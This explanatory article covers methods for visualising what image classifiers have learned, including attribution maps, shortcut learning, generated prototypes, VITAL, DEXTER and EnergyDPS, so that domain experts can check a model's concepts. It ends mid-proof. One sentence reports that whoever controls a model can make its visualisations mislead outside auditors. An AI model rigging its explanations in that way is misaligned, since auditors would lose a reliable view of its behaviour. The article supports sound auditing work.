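# Visualising what black-box models have learned so that domain experts can check their concepts

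## What does it mean to see what a model has learned?

A machine-learning model is a program that gets most of its behaviour from examples. Developers give it thousands of photographs, medical scans or loan records labelled with the right answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match. Nobody writes down what a dent, a melanoma or a risky borrower is. The model learns a working concept of each, which may differ from that of a claims assessor, a dermatologist or a credit officer even where their answers mostly agree. A concept here is any property or kind of thing that a person can name and a model may respond to, such as a dent or a high level of debt. Researchers in explainable AI have built many ways to show what a model has learned as pictures, curves, lists of named properties or short sets of rules that a person can inspect. Domain experts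 are well placed to check the model's concepts in these views because they know the subject, whether or not they know any machine learning.

### A car-damage project in Thailand

KASIKORN Business-Technology Group (KBTG) Labs, a Thai technology company, worked with Muang Thai Insurance and Google Cloud on software to assess vehicle damage from claims photos. *Formulating a more effective way to identify vehicle damage with Explainable AI* (Chetprayoon and Katsuragi, 2023) describes the project. An engineer at KBTG Labs and a consultant at Google Cloud wrote it, so the account comes from the software's developer and the vendor of the explanation tool the team used.

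Until then, staff at the insurer and its intermediaries had checked every claim by hand. The photos were poor training data because some were taken from too far away, some were so close that nobody could tell which part of the car they showed, and some had wrong descriptions. The team built a filter for image quality and found that choosing photos taken at a suitable distance improved precision (the share of the model's alarms that are right) and recall (the share of real cases it finds) by about 30%.

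The team then applied Google's Vertex Explainable AI to the damage classifier. The tool produces attribution maps, overlays that mark which parts of an input most affected the model's output. In the published example, the classifier had correctly labelled a photo as showing a break, and the overlay's green dots clustered on the car's light. Chetprayoon and Katsuragi concluded that the model was responding to the damaged object as well as to the damage. The original design had kept damage classification separate from object detection, but because of the maps, the team decided to identify damage through object detection, which requires a model to locate each thing it names instead of giving one label to the whole photo. They hoped this would reduce the influence of whatever surrounded the damage.

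A view of the model changed a design decision, but Chetprayoon and Katsuragi call their reading a hypothesis. They give no results for the redesigned system, so it is unclear whether it judged damage better. Google Cloud deprecated the tool on March 16, 2026, and will shut it down a year later. Google Cloud points users to two open-source libraries, SHAP and LIME, that also estimate how much each part of an input contributed.

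### How a classifier gets its classes

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as "dent", "scratch" and "break". If it is a neural network, it passes a photo's pixel values through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation for that photo. The last layer gives one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all classes. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for dent, scratch and break become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

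Training compares these probabilities with the label the assessor gave the photo. A penalty, called the loss, grows as the probability of the right class falls. Training shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The label "break" doesn't record why the assessor chose it. If lit lamps are common in the photos with that label, relying on them also lowers the loss, and the weights will come to reflect this.

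### Why high accuracy leaves the question open

Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines accuracy as the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions. Developers usually measure it on a test set, a random portion of the data that they keep out of training. This portion has the same peculiarities as the rest of the data, so a model that relies on them can still score well.

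In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the shapes moved to other corners, because it had learned position. Sorting by shape, position or number of white pixels would have passed the ordinary test, which used the same layout as the training images. The paper calls a rule a shortcut if it passes that test but fails once conditions change. In one real case it cites, a classifier detected pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, but poorly in X-rays from elsewhere. It had learned to recognise each hospital, for example by a metal token on the scan, and had learned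 the rate of pneumonia there.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a set of lecture notes written largely by an AI model and accompanied by working code, deliberately gives a network a shortcut. A small network first learned to tell cats from automobiles with 86.5% accuracy. A second network trained on the same photos, but with a small white square added to the top left corner of every automobile photo. Its accuracy was 98.0% on test photos with the square and 63.0% on photos without it, where guessing would give about 50%. Testing only on photos with the square would have made the worse network look better.

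The white square is a spurious correlation, a link that holds in the training data but is no part of what the model is meant to judge. Statistics alone cannot identify one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) leave that judgement to domain expertise. In their example, a hospital's tag on a hand X-ray has no clinical bearing on the patient's age, but confirming this takes some knowledge of radiology. The Thai car light is harder to judge. An assessor would examine the same spot if the lamp was cracked, but if it was undamaged and merely lit, the model had picked up something irrelevant.

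### What an attribution map shows

The simplest attribution map for images, the saliency map, comes from a gradient. For each pixel, a program computes how much the class score would change if that pixel changed very slightly, and makes the pixel brighter the larger the effect. These maps tend to be speckled. Grad-CAM, a widely used alternative, works on a late layer of the network, where activations form a stack of coarse grids. It averages the gradient over each grid to get that grid's weight, computes the weighted sum of the grids, and sets negative values to zero. The result is a blurry heatmap that a program can stretch over the photo.

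Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* describes two further methods for images. Integrated gradients fades the photo in from a baseline, such as an all-black image, averages the gradients along the way and multiplies them by the pixel values to score each pixel. XRAI then pools these scores over regions and ranks the regions, which suit ordinary photos of cars better than scattered dots do. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* warns that changing the baseline may significantly change the scores and their interpretation.

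Saliency and Grad-CAM maps can reveal that a network relies on a shortcut. On photos with a white square in the corner, the brightest point for Birchfield's rigged network fell inside the square in 96% of saliency maps and all Grad-CAM maps. It never did for the unrigged network. On photos without the square, the brightest point for the rigged network was still in that corner in 56% of saliency maps and 92% of Grad-CAM maps.

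*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a less encouraging result. A network learned to recognise sheep by a patch that the researchers had added to the training images, and it then mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A Grad-CAM map of one such mistake did not reveal the patch, because it was not in the picture. The researchers had to go back to the training images to find it. Unlike an assessor, Birchfield knew in advance which corner to check.

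Maps can also highlight features that a network ignores. Adebayo and colleagues trained some networks to depend on a visible tag and others to ignore it. They confirmed the difference by adding the tag to clean images. A network counted as dependent if the tag switched its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time. Four gradient-based methods could find the tag when a network used it, but they also tended to highlight it when the network ignored it. On a similarity scale where two unrelated images score close to zero, maps from normal networks scored between 0.41 and 0.81 against a map that marked only the tag. When networks depended on a blurred background instead, none of the methods revealed it reliably.

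Even an accurate map gives only a location and leaves the viewer to guess what mattered there. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023), maps for a "big nose" classifier and a "pointy nose" classifier both highlight the nose. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe a network that estimates people's ages. Its maps mark the eyes of a small child, a young adult and an old person alike, although the features behind the estimates include large irises in one case and heavy wrinkles in another. An assessor cares about what the model responds to in the marked area. If a map highlights a headlamp, that could be a crack, a reflection, the glow of the bulb or the outline of the lamp.

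A model can also name the damage to a car correctly without locating it correctly, so a correct label is weak evidence that the model has found the right part of the car. Hogale, Pai and Ravi (2026), in *Grounding Agentic VLMs with Dedicated Segmentation for Fine-Grained Vehicle Damage Assessment*, tested a vision-language model, which takes images and answers in text, on photos of damaged cars. It named the type of damage correctly 87.3% of the time, but when asked where the damage was, it reported damage in reflections and missed long scratches. That model was small and compressed, but a larger one, given only the photo, still wrote reports asserting damage that human labels did not support in 78 of 100 cases.

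### One decision or a whole class

An attribution map explains a single decision. Google Cloud cautions that what a user learns from one map may not hold for the class, let alone for the model, and suggests combining attributions over many cases. This works well for a table of loan applications, where the debt column always means debt, but badly for photos, where a feature such as a car's headlamp appears in a different place each time.

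Other views show what the model has learned about the class "break" across all photos. A program can generate a prototype, a single example that represents the class as the model has learned it, or retrieve the real photos that score highest. Achtibat and colleagues call views of one decision local and views of the model's general knowledge global, and they note that each is partial. For example, a global view can show that the model has a feature for round, shiny objects, but not whether that feature affected the decision on a particular claim. An assessor handling a disputed claim needs the local view, while an insurer deciding whether to deploy the model has more use for the global one.

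It is easy to expect too much of these explanations. Gupta, Lim and Golbin's *Damaged Car Parts Segmentation for auto claims* describes another insurance project, at the consultancy PwC, which used LIME to "ensure the correctness of the model" by returning the image parts behind each decision. Google Cloud claims less for its own maps, saying that attributions alone cannot show whether a model is fair or of sound quality.

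### Two meanings of "black box"

People call a model a black box in two different situations. In the first, the model is opaque, so its users cannot understand how it works even if they have all its code and weights. In the second, they have only limited access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and study outputs, and white-box access as full access to weights, activations and gradients. It calls access to training data, documentation and other information about development "outside-the-box" access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) adds a common middle case, in which a company deploys someone else's model and can read its logs but not its weights.

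A model can be a black box because its users cannot interpret its inner workings, even if they have its files, or because they have no access to those workings. KBTG's classifier was a black box only in the first sense, since KBTG could compute gradients on it. A bank that rents a credit score from a supplier faces both problems. Domain experts face the first problem in either case, and the visualisations that someone can prepare for them depend on access to the model.

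| View | What the expert gets | What its maker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based attribution map | An overlay on one input | Weights and gradients |
| LIME or sampled Shapley values | Scores for parts of one input | Outputs only |
| Generated prototype | An artificial example of a class | Usually gradients |
| Top-scoring real examples | Photos or records from a collection | Outputs and the collection |
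| Nearest real examples | Cases the network represents in a similar way | Activations and, often, the training data |
| Altered image | A before-and-after pair | Outputs for edits by hand; often gradients for automatic ones |
| Concept activation vector | A measure of how a named concept affects a class | Activations, gradients and examples of the concept |
| Partial dependence curve | Average output as one input varies | Outputs and a set of realistic cases |
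| Surrogate model | A short set of rules or a small tree that imitates the model | Outputs and a set of realistic cases |

A method that needs only a model's outputs is easy to apply. However, Casper and colleagues note that such evaluations depend on which inputs the evaluator thinks to try, and that explanations based on outputs alone are often unreliable.

### What an expert would ask

Expert probing means using a visualisation to form a suspicion about the model and testing it on new cases. An assessor who sees a heatmap highlight a headlamp might collect photos of undamaged cars with their lights on and count how often the model reports a break. The count is informative even if the heatmap was misleading, because it comes from the model's outputs.

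Researchers in mechanistic interpretability reverse-engineer the network, trying to work out which internal components compute what and how these combine into an answer. This requires weights, activations and a good deal of training in the subject, whereas probing requires someone who knows cars. Probing can show that lit lamps cause false alarms without identifying the units responsible, and it may miss a fault that no one suspects.

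An insurer might use a classifier that takes one claims photo of a car and returns scores for dent, scratch, break and no damage. Techsauce's *KBTG Teams with Muang Thai Insurance in Developing InsurTech* describes a related system for checking cars before insuring them, in which software marks the damage on customers' photos and a specialist team verifies the marks. An inspector who checked the classifier's output in a similar way would want to know whether it recognises a dent in a plain door with no lamp or badge in view, and whether it mistakes a tree's reflection for a scratch. The classifier could also learn to treat any close-up as a damaged car, because people step closer to photograph damage.

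A credit model takes a row of figures rather than an image, such as income, debt, missed payments and years in the current job, and returns the probability that the applicant will fail to repay. A credit officer would ask whether the predicted risk keeps rising with debt or dips at some point, which a curve can show. The officer would also ask whether a payment missed six years ago counts as much as one missed last month, and whether two applicants who differ only in their postcode get different predictions.

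## Can a model be made to produce its ideal example of a class?

An assessor who wants to know what a classifier has learned to treat as a dent could look at the picture that scores highest for "dent". A program can create such a picture by changing its pixels to raise that score while keeping the classifier's weights fixed, whereas training changes the weights and keeps the photos fixed. Researchers call this method activation maximisation and the resulting picture a feature visualisation. A picture made for a whole class can serve as that class's prototype.

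### Climbing towards a higher score

The program starts with an image of random noise. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of 150,528 numbers, and the program picks each one at random. It runs the image through the network, reads off the logit for "dent", and computes the gradient of that logit with respect to the pixels. For each number, the gradient shows whether increasing or decreasing it would raise the logit, and how strongly. The program moves all the numbers a small step in the direction that raises the logit, then repeats the process with the new image hundreds or thousands of times.

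In symbols, h_c(x) is the logit for class c when the input is image x. The program looks for

x* = arg max h_c(x),

the image x that makes h_c(x) as large as possible. Each step replaces x with x + η∇h_c(x), where ∇h_c(x) is the gradient and η is the step size. A saliency map uses the same gradient, but computes it once for a real photo and displays it. Here the program follows it uphill. It may stop at a nearby peak that is not the highest one, so runs from different noise can end in different pictures.

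*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) shows images from three stages of such a run on ResNet-18, a widely used image network. The target was an internal feature that is active mainly for golf balls. The first image is noise, the second contains circular shapes, and the third has the recognisable texture of a golf ball.

The program could maximise the probability of "dent" instead of its logit, but softmax also raises that probability when the logits for other classes fall. In the earlier example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 gave a dent a probability of 0.67. Lowering the logits for scratch and break to −3 and −4 raises it to 0.99, although the logit for dent is still 2. A picture made this way might mainly show the absence of scratches.

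### From single units to whole classes

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) named activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They first considered collecting the real images that activated a unit most strongly, but saw no easy way to tell what those images had in common or which part of each mattered. So they searched among all possible images for one that strongly activated the unit. After each step they rescaled the image so that the overall size of its pixel values matched the training average, since larger pixel values alone might otherwise increase the activation. Their networks had learned from 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. For each unit they tried nine random starts, and to their surprise most led to roughly the same pattern.

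In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) extended the method from hidden units to named classes, using a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photos sorted into 1,000 classes. They started with an all-zero image, adjusted it to maximise the class score minus λ‖x‖², a penalty that grows with the size of the pixel values, and then added the average training image. The resulting pictures were recognisable, and a single one could combine several aspects of a class's appearance. Maximising the class probability instead gave less distinct pictures, which they attributed to the fact that lowering the scores of other classes also raises the probability.

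Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, had the same experience with probabilities, though they acknowledged that softmax may simply be harder to optimise through. Their main contribution was a method that produced much clearer pictures. *Probing the Probes* (2025) still uses it because plain optimisation often produces fine-grained artefacts.

### Why the highest-scoring image looks like noise

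Without any constraint, the program usually ends with a speckled pattern that scores extremely well but means nothing to a person. Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the score. Close to any given image, the logit behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01. If the program shifts each of the 150,528 numbers by one brightness level out of 255, always in the direction that raises the logit, the total increase is about 5.9. Nobody would notice the change to the image, but if the other logits stayed where they were, the odds in favour of "dent" would be more than 350 times higher.

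Drawing a dent requires coordinated changes to a limited area, while speckle can use every pixel at once. Real photos rarely contain such speckle, so training does little to make the network ignore it. Olah and colleagues link these patterns to adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. They also suspect that the network's design contributes, since many networks skip across the image in strides or pool neighbouring values, and both operations leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

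Whoever makes a prototype therefore has to include a preference for images that look like photographs, but each such preference adds something to the picture that did not come from the network.

### What each remedy does to the picture

The simplest remedy subtracts a penalty from the score for differences between neighbouring pixels, so speckle lowers the score much more than smooth areas do. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Olah and colleagues point out that both methods also discourage genuine edges. This could matter for car damage, because a scratch is little more than a thin edge. If the penalty is strong, an assessor might see a picture without scratches even though the network uses scratches to recognise the class.

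With random movement, the program shifts, rotates or resizes the image slightly before each step and computes the gradient for the moved version. Speckle raises the score only while each dot lines up with particular weights, so it stops working after a shift of a few pixels, while a broad shape still raises the score. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to five degrees and changed its size by up to 5%. But movement can hide a network's reliance on position. Geirhos and colleagues' network told stars from moons by where they appeared in the image, which would be hard to detect from a picture that had been shifted at every step.

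A program can also build the image by adjusting waves instead of pixels. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate from one pixel to the next. Broad waves carry most of the energy in photographs. Olah and colleagues rescaled the waves so that every frequency had equal energy, then optimised the rescaled waves for 2,560 steps. Broad shapes then develop faster, while fine patterns remain possible. The pictures looked much better, but the team could not tell whether the change only sped up the search or also led it to different images.

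The strongest remedy is a learned prior, which uses a second model, a generator, that has learned what photographs look like. The program searches only among images that the generator can produce. According to Olah and colleagues, this gives the most realistic pictures but makes it unclear which parts come from the network under study. Suppose a damage classifier responds to any dark, curved shading. The generator might produce a complete car door, including the handle and panel gaps, because such shading often appears on doors in its training photos. An assessor would see a convincing dent and wrongly conclude that the classifier had learned about cars.

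A clear picture may also show only part of what the network has learned. One unit that Olah and colleagues studied seemed to respond to the top of a dog's head, since its picture had two eyes and downward curves. They then generated several pictures together and rewarded them for being different. The pictures shared a fur-like texture, but some had no eyes. A real photo of a spoon with a similar texture and colour also activated the unit. Rewarding difference can also add irrelevant details, including stray eyes. A single prototype is likely to leave something out for a class such as "dent", which covers both a shallow hollow in a door and a crumpled bumper.

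### Prototype Generation

In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) tried to generate natural-looking pictures of a class without a second model. They define a prototype as an input that maximises the class's logit while keeping the network's internal activations close to those for natural images.

Their program begins with random pixels, which can favour some classes by accident. To remove this bias, it first adjusts the pixels until every class has roughly the same probability, minimising a quantity they call the probability variance loss.

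The main phase combines two losses. One is the negative of the chosen class's logit, so lowering it raises the logit. The other, the high-frequency loss, penalises large differences between adjacent pixels. The program optimises the pixels directly because Tagade and Rumbelow found that the Fourier form made pictures less representative of the class. It takes 512 steps at a learning rate of 0.05 with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel.

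At each step the program also transforms the image at random, far more strongly than the 2017 recipe does. It rotates the image by up to 180 degrees, shifts it by up to half its width and height, and scales it to between 0.7 and 1.3 times its size. Tagade and Rumbelow chose these settings using path similarity, which measures how alike two inputs' activations are, layer by layer. They tried all 125 combinations of five options each for scale, rotation and shift. For each combination they made a goldfish prototype with ResNet-18 and compared the prototype's activations with the average for 100 goldfish photos.

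The winning combination had an average path similarity of 0.564. The runner-up had 0.563, although it allowed only 30 degrees of rotation. An expert should therefore read little into which way up an object appears in these prototypes, since quite different limits on rotation scored almost the same. The tuning also qualifies the paper's description of the method as independent of data, because it used photos, all from one class, even though making a prototype requires none.

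### The academic gown and the mortarboard

For the ImageNet class "academic gown", ResNet-18's prototype prominently showed a light-skinned face. Tagade and Rumbelow predicted that the network would recognise gowns more reliably on lighter-skinned people. They collected 50 photos of lighter-skinned and 50 of darker-skinned people in gowns from the internet, and tried to keep image quality, setting and size similar. The network classified 72.5% of the first set correctly, with an average probability of 0.62 for "academic gown", and 60% of the second set, with an average of 0.54. They then inspected the ImageNet training photos and found that lighter-skinned people were over-represented.

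The accuracy gap of 12.5 percentage points is not clearly larger than chance could produce. If both sets had the same true accuracy, estimated at 66.25%, the difference between two sets of 50 photos would have a standard error of about 9.5 points. The observed gap therefore has a z-score of about 1.3, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, almost one time in five. Each set would need about 110 photos for the same gap to pass the usual threshold of z = 1.96.

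The percentages also don't fit the stated sample, because 72.5% of 50 photos is 36.25 photos. Both percentages would fit sets of 40, with 29 and 24 correct answers, and z would then be about 1.2. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

Tagade and Rumbelow made a second prediction by comparing two prototypes. The one for "mortarboard", the flat square cap worn at graduations, had a much fainter face than the one for "academic gown". They inferred that the network treated a face as evidence for a gown, and predicted that it would mistake mortarboards for gowns when a face was present. They tested this on photos of mortarboards without gowns. Accuracy was 92.3% when there was no face and 70.5% when there was one.

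This is better evidence than the gown test. The paper does not give the number of mortarboard photos, but with 50 in each set z would be about 2.8, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The mistakes also went in the predicted direction, with the average probability for "academic gown" rising from 0.05 to 0.25 when a face was present and that for "mortarboard" falling from 0.77 to 0.67. Photos with faces might be harder to classify for other reasons, such as the cap filling less of the frame, but this would not so easily explain why the probability rose for gowns in particular.

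*Prototype Generation* claims in its abstract that the method reveals biases that quantitative tests on a data set cannot identify. But in both cases, the evidence came from counting correct answers on sorted photos. The prototypes helped by suggesting which photos to collect. How often they would help in this way is unknown, because the paper describes only two classes and does not explain how they were chosen.

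### Matching the statistics of real photos

Later methods aim for more realistic pictures, and each draws on a different outside source to get them. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses real photos of the class instead of maximising the logit. It chooses 50 training photos at random from the class, runs them through the network and records the activations at several layers. It then adjusts a noise image until the image's activations have a similar distribution.

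Each layer consists of many channels, and each channel is a grid with one activation for every position in the image. For each channel, the program sorts the activations from each of the 50 photos from lowest to highest, then averages the sorted lists rank by rank. It changes the generated image until its sorted lists match these averages. This discourages the repetition common in older pictures, because an image crowded with dog eyes would have too many high activations in the channel that responds to eyes. But sorting discards position, so the parts of an object may end up in the wrong places. Görgün and colleagues report trouble with complex scenes such as ambulances, and unrealistic structure in a Persian cat.

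VITAL used CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text, to measure how recognisable its pictures were. CLIP identified the right class for 66.6% of VITAL's pictures of ResNet50 classes, close to its 69.1% on real photos, but for only 6.7% of pictures made with the 2017 Fourier method. People also found VITAL's pictures easier to interpret.

Görgün and colleagues use no image generator, but the reference photos contribute a good deal to the pictures. When they deliberately added 5, 10 and 20 images from outside the class to the reference set, CLIP's success rate dropped from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3% respectively. The network under study didn't change, and it still assigned more than 99% of the pictures to the intended class. They present the gradual decline as a sign of stability compared with older methods. It also means that a picture can change considerably while the network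 and its classification stay the same.

Using photos of the right class doesn't remove the problem, because a network may register something in them without using it for the decision. If most photos labelled "break" include a lit headlamp, a picture that matches their activations will probably include one too, even if the headlamp has no effect on the "break" logit. VITAL has an optional correction that weights each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the target. For the mushroom class "agaric", the uncorrected picture showed a whole mushroom, while the corrected one showed only the cap and the colour of its spores. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between how easily people can understand the picture and how faithful it is to the network's reasoning. A more faithful picture would be more useful to an expert checking for shortcuts.

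### Searching for words that raise the score

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for words that produce a high-scoring picture when given to Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images by gradually removing noise. It starts with a sentence such as "a picture of a …", with one or more blanks. BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, fills the blanks, and a short list of adjustable numbers influences which words it picks. Stable Diffusion draws the sentence, and the classifier scores the picture. The program then passes the gradient back through all three models and adjusts the numbers so that BERT picks words whose pictures score higher. A second loss steers BERT towards the words that have worked best so far, because the gradient alone was too weak to guide the search.

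The words alone can reveal what a classifier relies on. Most water birds in the Waterbirds data set appear against water and most land birds against land, so a classifier can do well by using the background. For a classifier trained on this data set, DEXTER's words for water birds were "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor", and its words for land birds were "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard". An ornithologist would notice immediately that none of these words names a bird.

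DEXTER also writes reports on a class. It generates 50 images that the classifier assigns to the class, has ChatGPT-4o mini caption each one, and has a second instance of that model summarise the captions and judge whether the class is biased. Carnemolla and colleagues tested this on two classifiers that distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One had learned from balanced data, and the other from data in which they had included too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one.

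For the younger group, the report on the balanced classifier found no significant bias. The report on the skewed classifier mentioned an excess of men, but only as a "slight focus", listed after supposed biases towards certain skin tones and idealised facial features, neither of which the researchers had planted. The skin-tone finding might reflect the classifier, or the way Stable Diffusion tends to depict young people. The captioning step may also have contributed, because its instructions asked for each person's ethnicity and age but did not mention gender. A reader with only the report could not tell which of the three was responsible.

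One comparison in the paper helps to show how much of an image's success comes from the generator. Carnemolla and colleagues took 30 ImageNet classes and generated 100 images for each, either from the class name alone or from DEXTER's optimised words. They then counted how many images the classifier assigned to the intended class. For half of the classes, the classifier's five most important features all belonged to the object. In that half, the classifier assigned an average of 86.4 images out of 100 to the intended class when only the class name was used, and 87.9 when the optimised words were used. Stable Diffusion's ordinary picture of a tiger therefore worked almost as well as an optimised one, so such a picture reveals little about the classifier.

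For the other half, all five features were spurious. For dog sleds, none of the five included a sled. The class name succeeded for 43.1 images and the optimised words for 63.0. Results varied widely between classes, but the search added about 20 images by following the classifier's score. An expert could make the same comparison by viewing pictures generated from the class name beside the optimised ones. Features that appear only in the optimised pictures are the better clue to what the classifier responds to.

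Carnemolla and colleagues also checked whether the reports contained invented findings. They added the most prominent visual cue from each report to the sentence given to the generator, and the classifier's score rose. This suggests that the classifier responds to the cue, but it doesn't show whether the cue is a bias, since a genuine property of the class would also raise the score.

### Steering the generator directly

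Such a search can find only what words can describe. A classifier may respond to a texture or a pattern of reflections that has no short name, and no sentence will make the generator produce it. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) make this objection to DEXTER in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. They also object to methods that search for a single best image, such as VITAL, because an extreme image may be quite unlike the ones that normally activate the network.

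Their alternative, EnergyDPS, steers a diffusion model without any text. At each denoising step, the program estimates what the finished image will look like and runs this estimate through the network under study. It computes the gradient of the chosen activation and nudges the image in that direction before the next step. The aim is to draw images with a probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(β s(x)),

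where p(x) is how probable the image is according to the diffusion model, s(x) is the activation, and β sets the strength of the steering. At β = 0 the result is an ordinary sample from the generator. At β = 0.5, an image whose activation is 2 higher than that of an equally natural image becomes about 2.7 times as likely. The method produces a range of typical images instead of one extreme.

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 randomly chosen internal features of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network. They compared it with MACO, a refinement of the 2017 Fourier recipe, and with DiffExplainer, a prompt-based predecessor of DEXTER. They tuned all three to reach similar activations, which averaged 16.2 for EnergyDPS, 16.5 for MACO and 15.3 for DiffExplainer. EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, against 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for DiffExplainer, and human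 raters also found its pictures clearer. Since the features were about equally active in all three sets of pictures, they cannot account for the more natural look of EnergyDPS's pictures, which presumably comes mostly from the diffusion model.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues steered images towards a feature and a fixed text description at the same time. As they increased the text's influence, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, but the content of the images changed considerably. They therefore argue against mixing an outside goal, such as a class label, into the study of an internal feature. The result also means that very different images can activate the same feature about equally, so an expert needs to see several before guessing what the feature responds to.

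The preference for natural images could hide the faults that a check of a classifier is meant to find. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural evidence that the network uses. A generator trained on ordinary photos would rarely draw a white square in the corner, like the one Birchfield planted. Raising β gives the network more influence but makes the pictures stranger. Comparing samples at several values of β, starting from zero, would show which details appear only when the network influences the image. The experiments so far concern internal features, so it is not yet known how well the method would show an assessor what the network has learned about a class such as "dent".

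EnergyDPS is also slower than ordinary activation maximisation and needs more memory, because it runs a diffusion model through many denoising steps. Vis-Lens, the system presented in *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026), avoids a separate search for each image. It combines a diffusion model with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes. It arranges these codes according to the chosen unit's activations, so that changing a code directly produces an image that strongly activates the unit. Zhao and Wang report stronger control over activations and more realistic images than a recent competing method, both for artificial networks and for regions of the human visual cortex measured with brain scans.

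## How far can a generated ideal example be trusted?

A generated picture of a dent may score higher for "dent" than any real photo, but an assessor wants to know how the classifier handles real photos. The picture helps only if the classifier processes it in much the same way. If the high score comes from different processing, the picture may show little about how the classifier scores a claims photo.

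In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) studied how far generated ideal examples can be trusted, using an experiment and a set of proofs. They also showed that whoever controls a model can make its visualisations misleading, so an outside auditor should not rely on them alone. The experiment and most of the proofs concern models that nobody has tampered with.

### Comparing routes through the network

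Photos of cats have features in common, such as paws, so they should activate some of the same units as they pass through a network. A good generated image of a cat should activate those units too. Geirhos and colleagues turned this expectation into a sanity check based on path similarity.

They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation. For each image, a program ranks the activations in a layer from highest to lowest, then calculates how well the two rankings agree. With n activations, and d for the difference between an activation's two ranks, the correlation is

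ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. Suppose five units rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on a photo of a dented door. If only the top two swap places on a second photo, its correlation with the first is 0.9. If the same units rank 2, 5, 3, 1, 4 on a generated picture, its correlation with the first photo is 0.

Even unrelated photos usually have some similarity, and the amount varies by layer. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescaled the results for each layer so that 1 is the average similarity between photos of the same class and 0 is the average similarity between photos of different classes.

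They applied the check to Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, and to pictures made with the 2017 Fourier method. Comparing all the validation photos across the network's 138 layers and sub-layers would have taken about 1,800 years, so they chose ten classes at random, generated ten pictures for each and calculated a sample of the comparisons, leaving out photos the network misclassified.

In the first two thirds of the network, the generated pictures resembled photos of their own class about as little as photos of other classes do, so a generated cat was no closer to real cats than a photo of a pizza would be. Similarity rose only in the last third. The mismatch extended into layers whose units earlier research had linked to parts of objects. It would matter little if it were confined to the earliest layers, which respond to edges and colours. The rise in the last third is weak reassurance,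 because the program had optimised the pictures for the final score, which the last layers feed into directly.

Two other measures of correlation gave the same result. To check whether the pictures failed merely because they were unlike the training photos, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the baseline comparisons with two other photo collections, one containing only things outside the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, same-class photos from these collections still resembled each other much more than the generated pictures resembled ImageNet photos. An ordinary change of photo collection therefore does not explain the failure.

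More recent evidence also suggests that images can reach a high score in separate ways. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026), a program makes sparse edits to a white canvas until an image encoder, a network that turns images into lists of numbers, rates the result as very similar to a target. When the researchers gradually blended these images into real photos of the target, similarity often fell sharply and recovered only as the photo came to dominate, so the nearly blank images were not simply faint versions of the photos.

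Many older pictures also fail a much simpler test, which is whether the network assigns them to the intended class. When Görgün and colleagues fed generated pictures back into ResNet50, the network they had been made for, only 21% of the Fourier pictures and 29% of those from MACO, the later refinement, passed. An expert should ask for this result before discussing what a picture shows.

### What the highest and lowest scores leave open

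A better visualisation method might pass the sanity check, so Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a user could learn from a perfect visualisation. They assumed that the user receives the inputs with the highest and lowest possible scores, along with those scores, and must then predict the score of a new input. They argue that if the pictures do not improve such predictions, the user has not gained a meaningful understanding of the model from them.

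Always predicting the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores requires no insight into the function, and the error can never exceed half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for a black-box function, no rule based on the two extremes can guarantee a smaller worst-case error.

A single input x that runs from 0 to 1 is enough to show why. Suppose the score is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. Two functions that fit are:

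- f(x) = 2x up to x = ½, and 1 from there on
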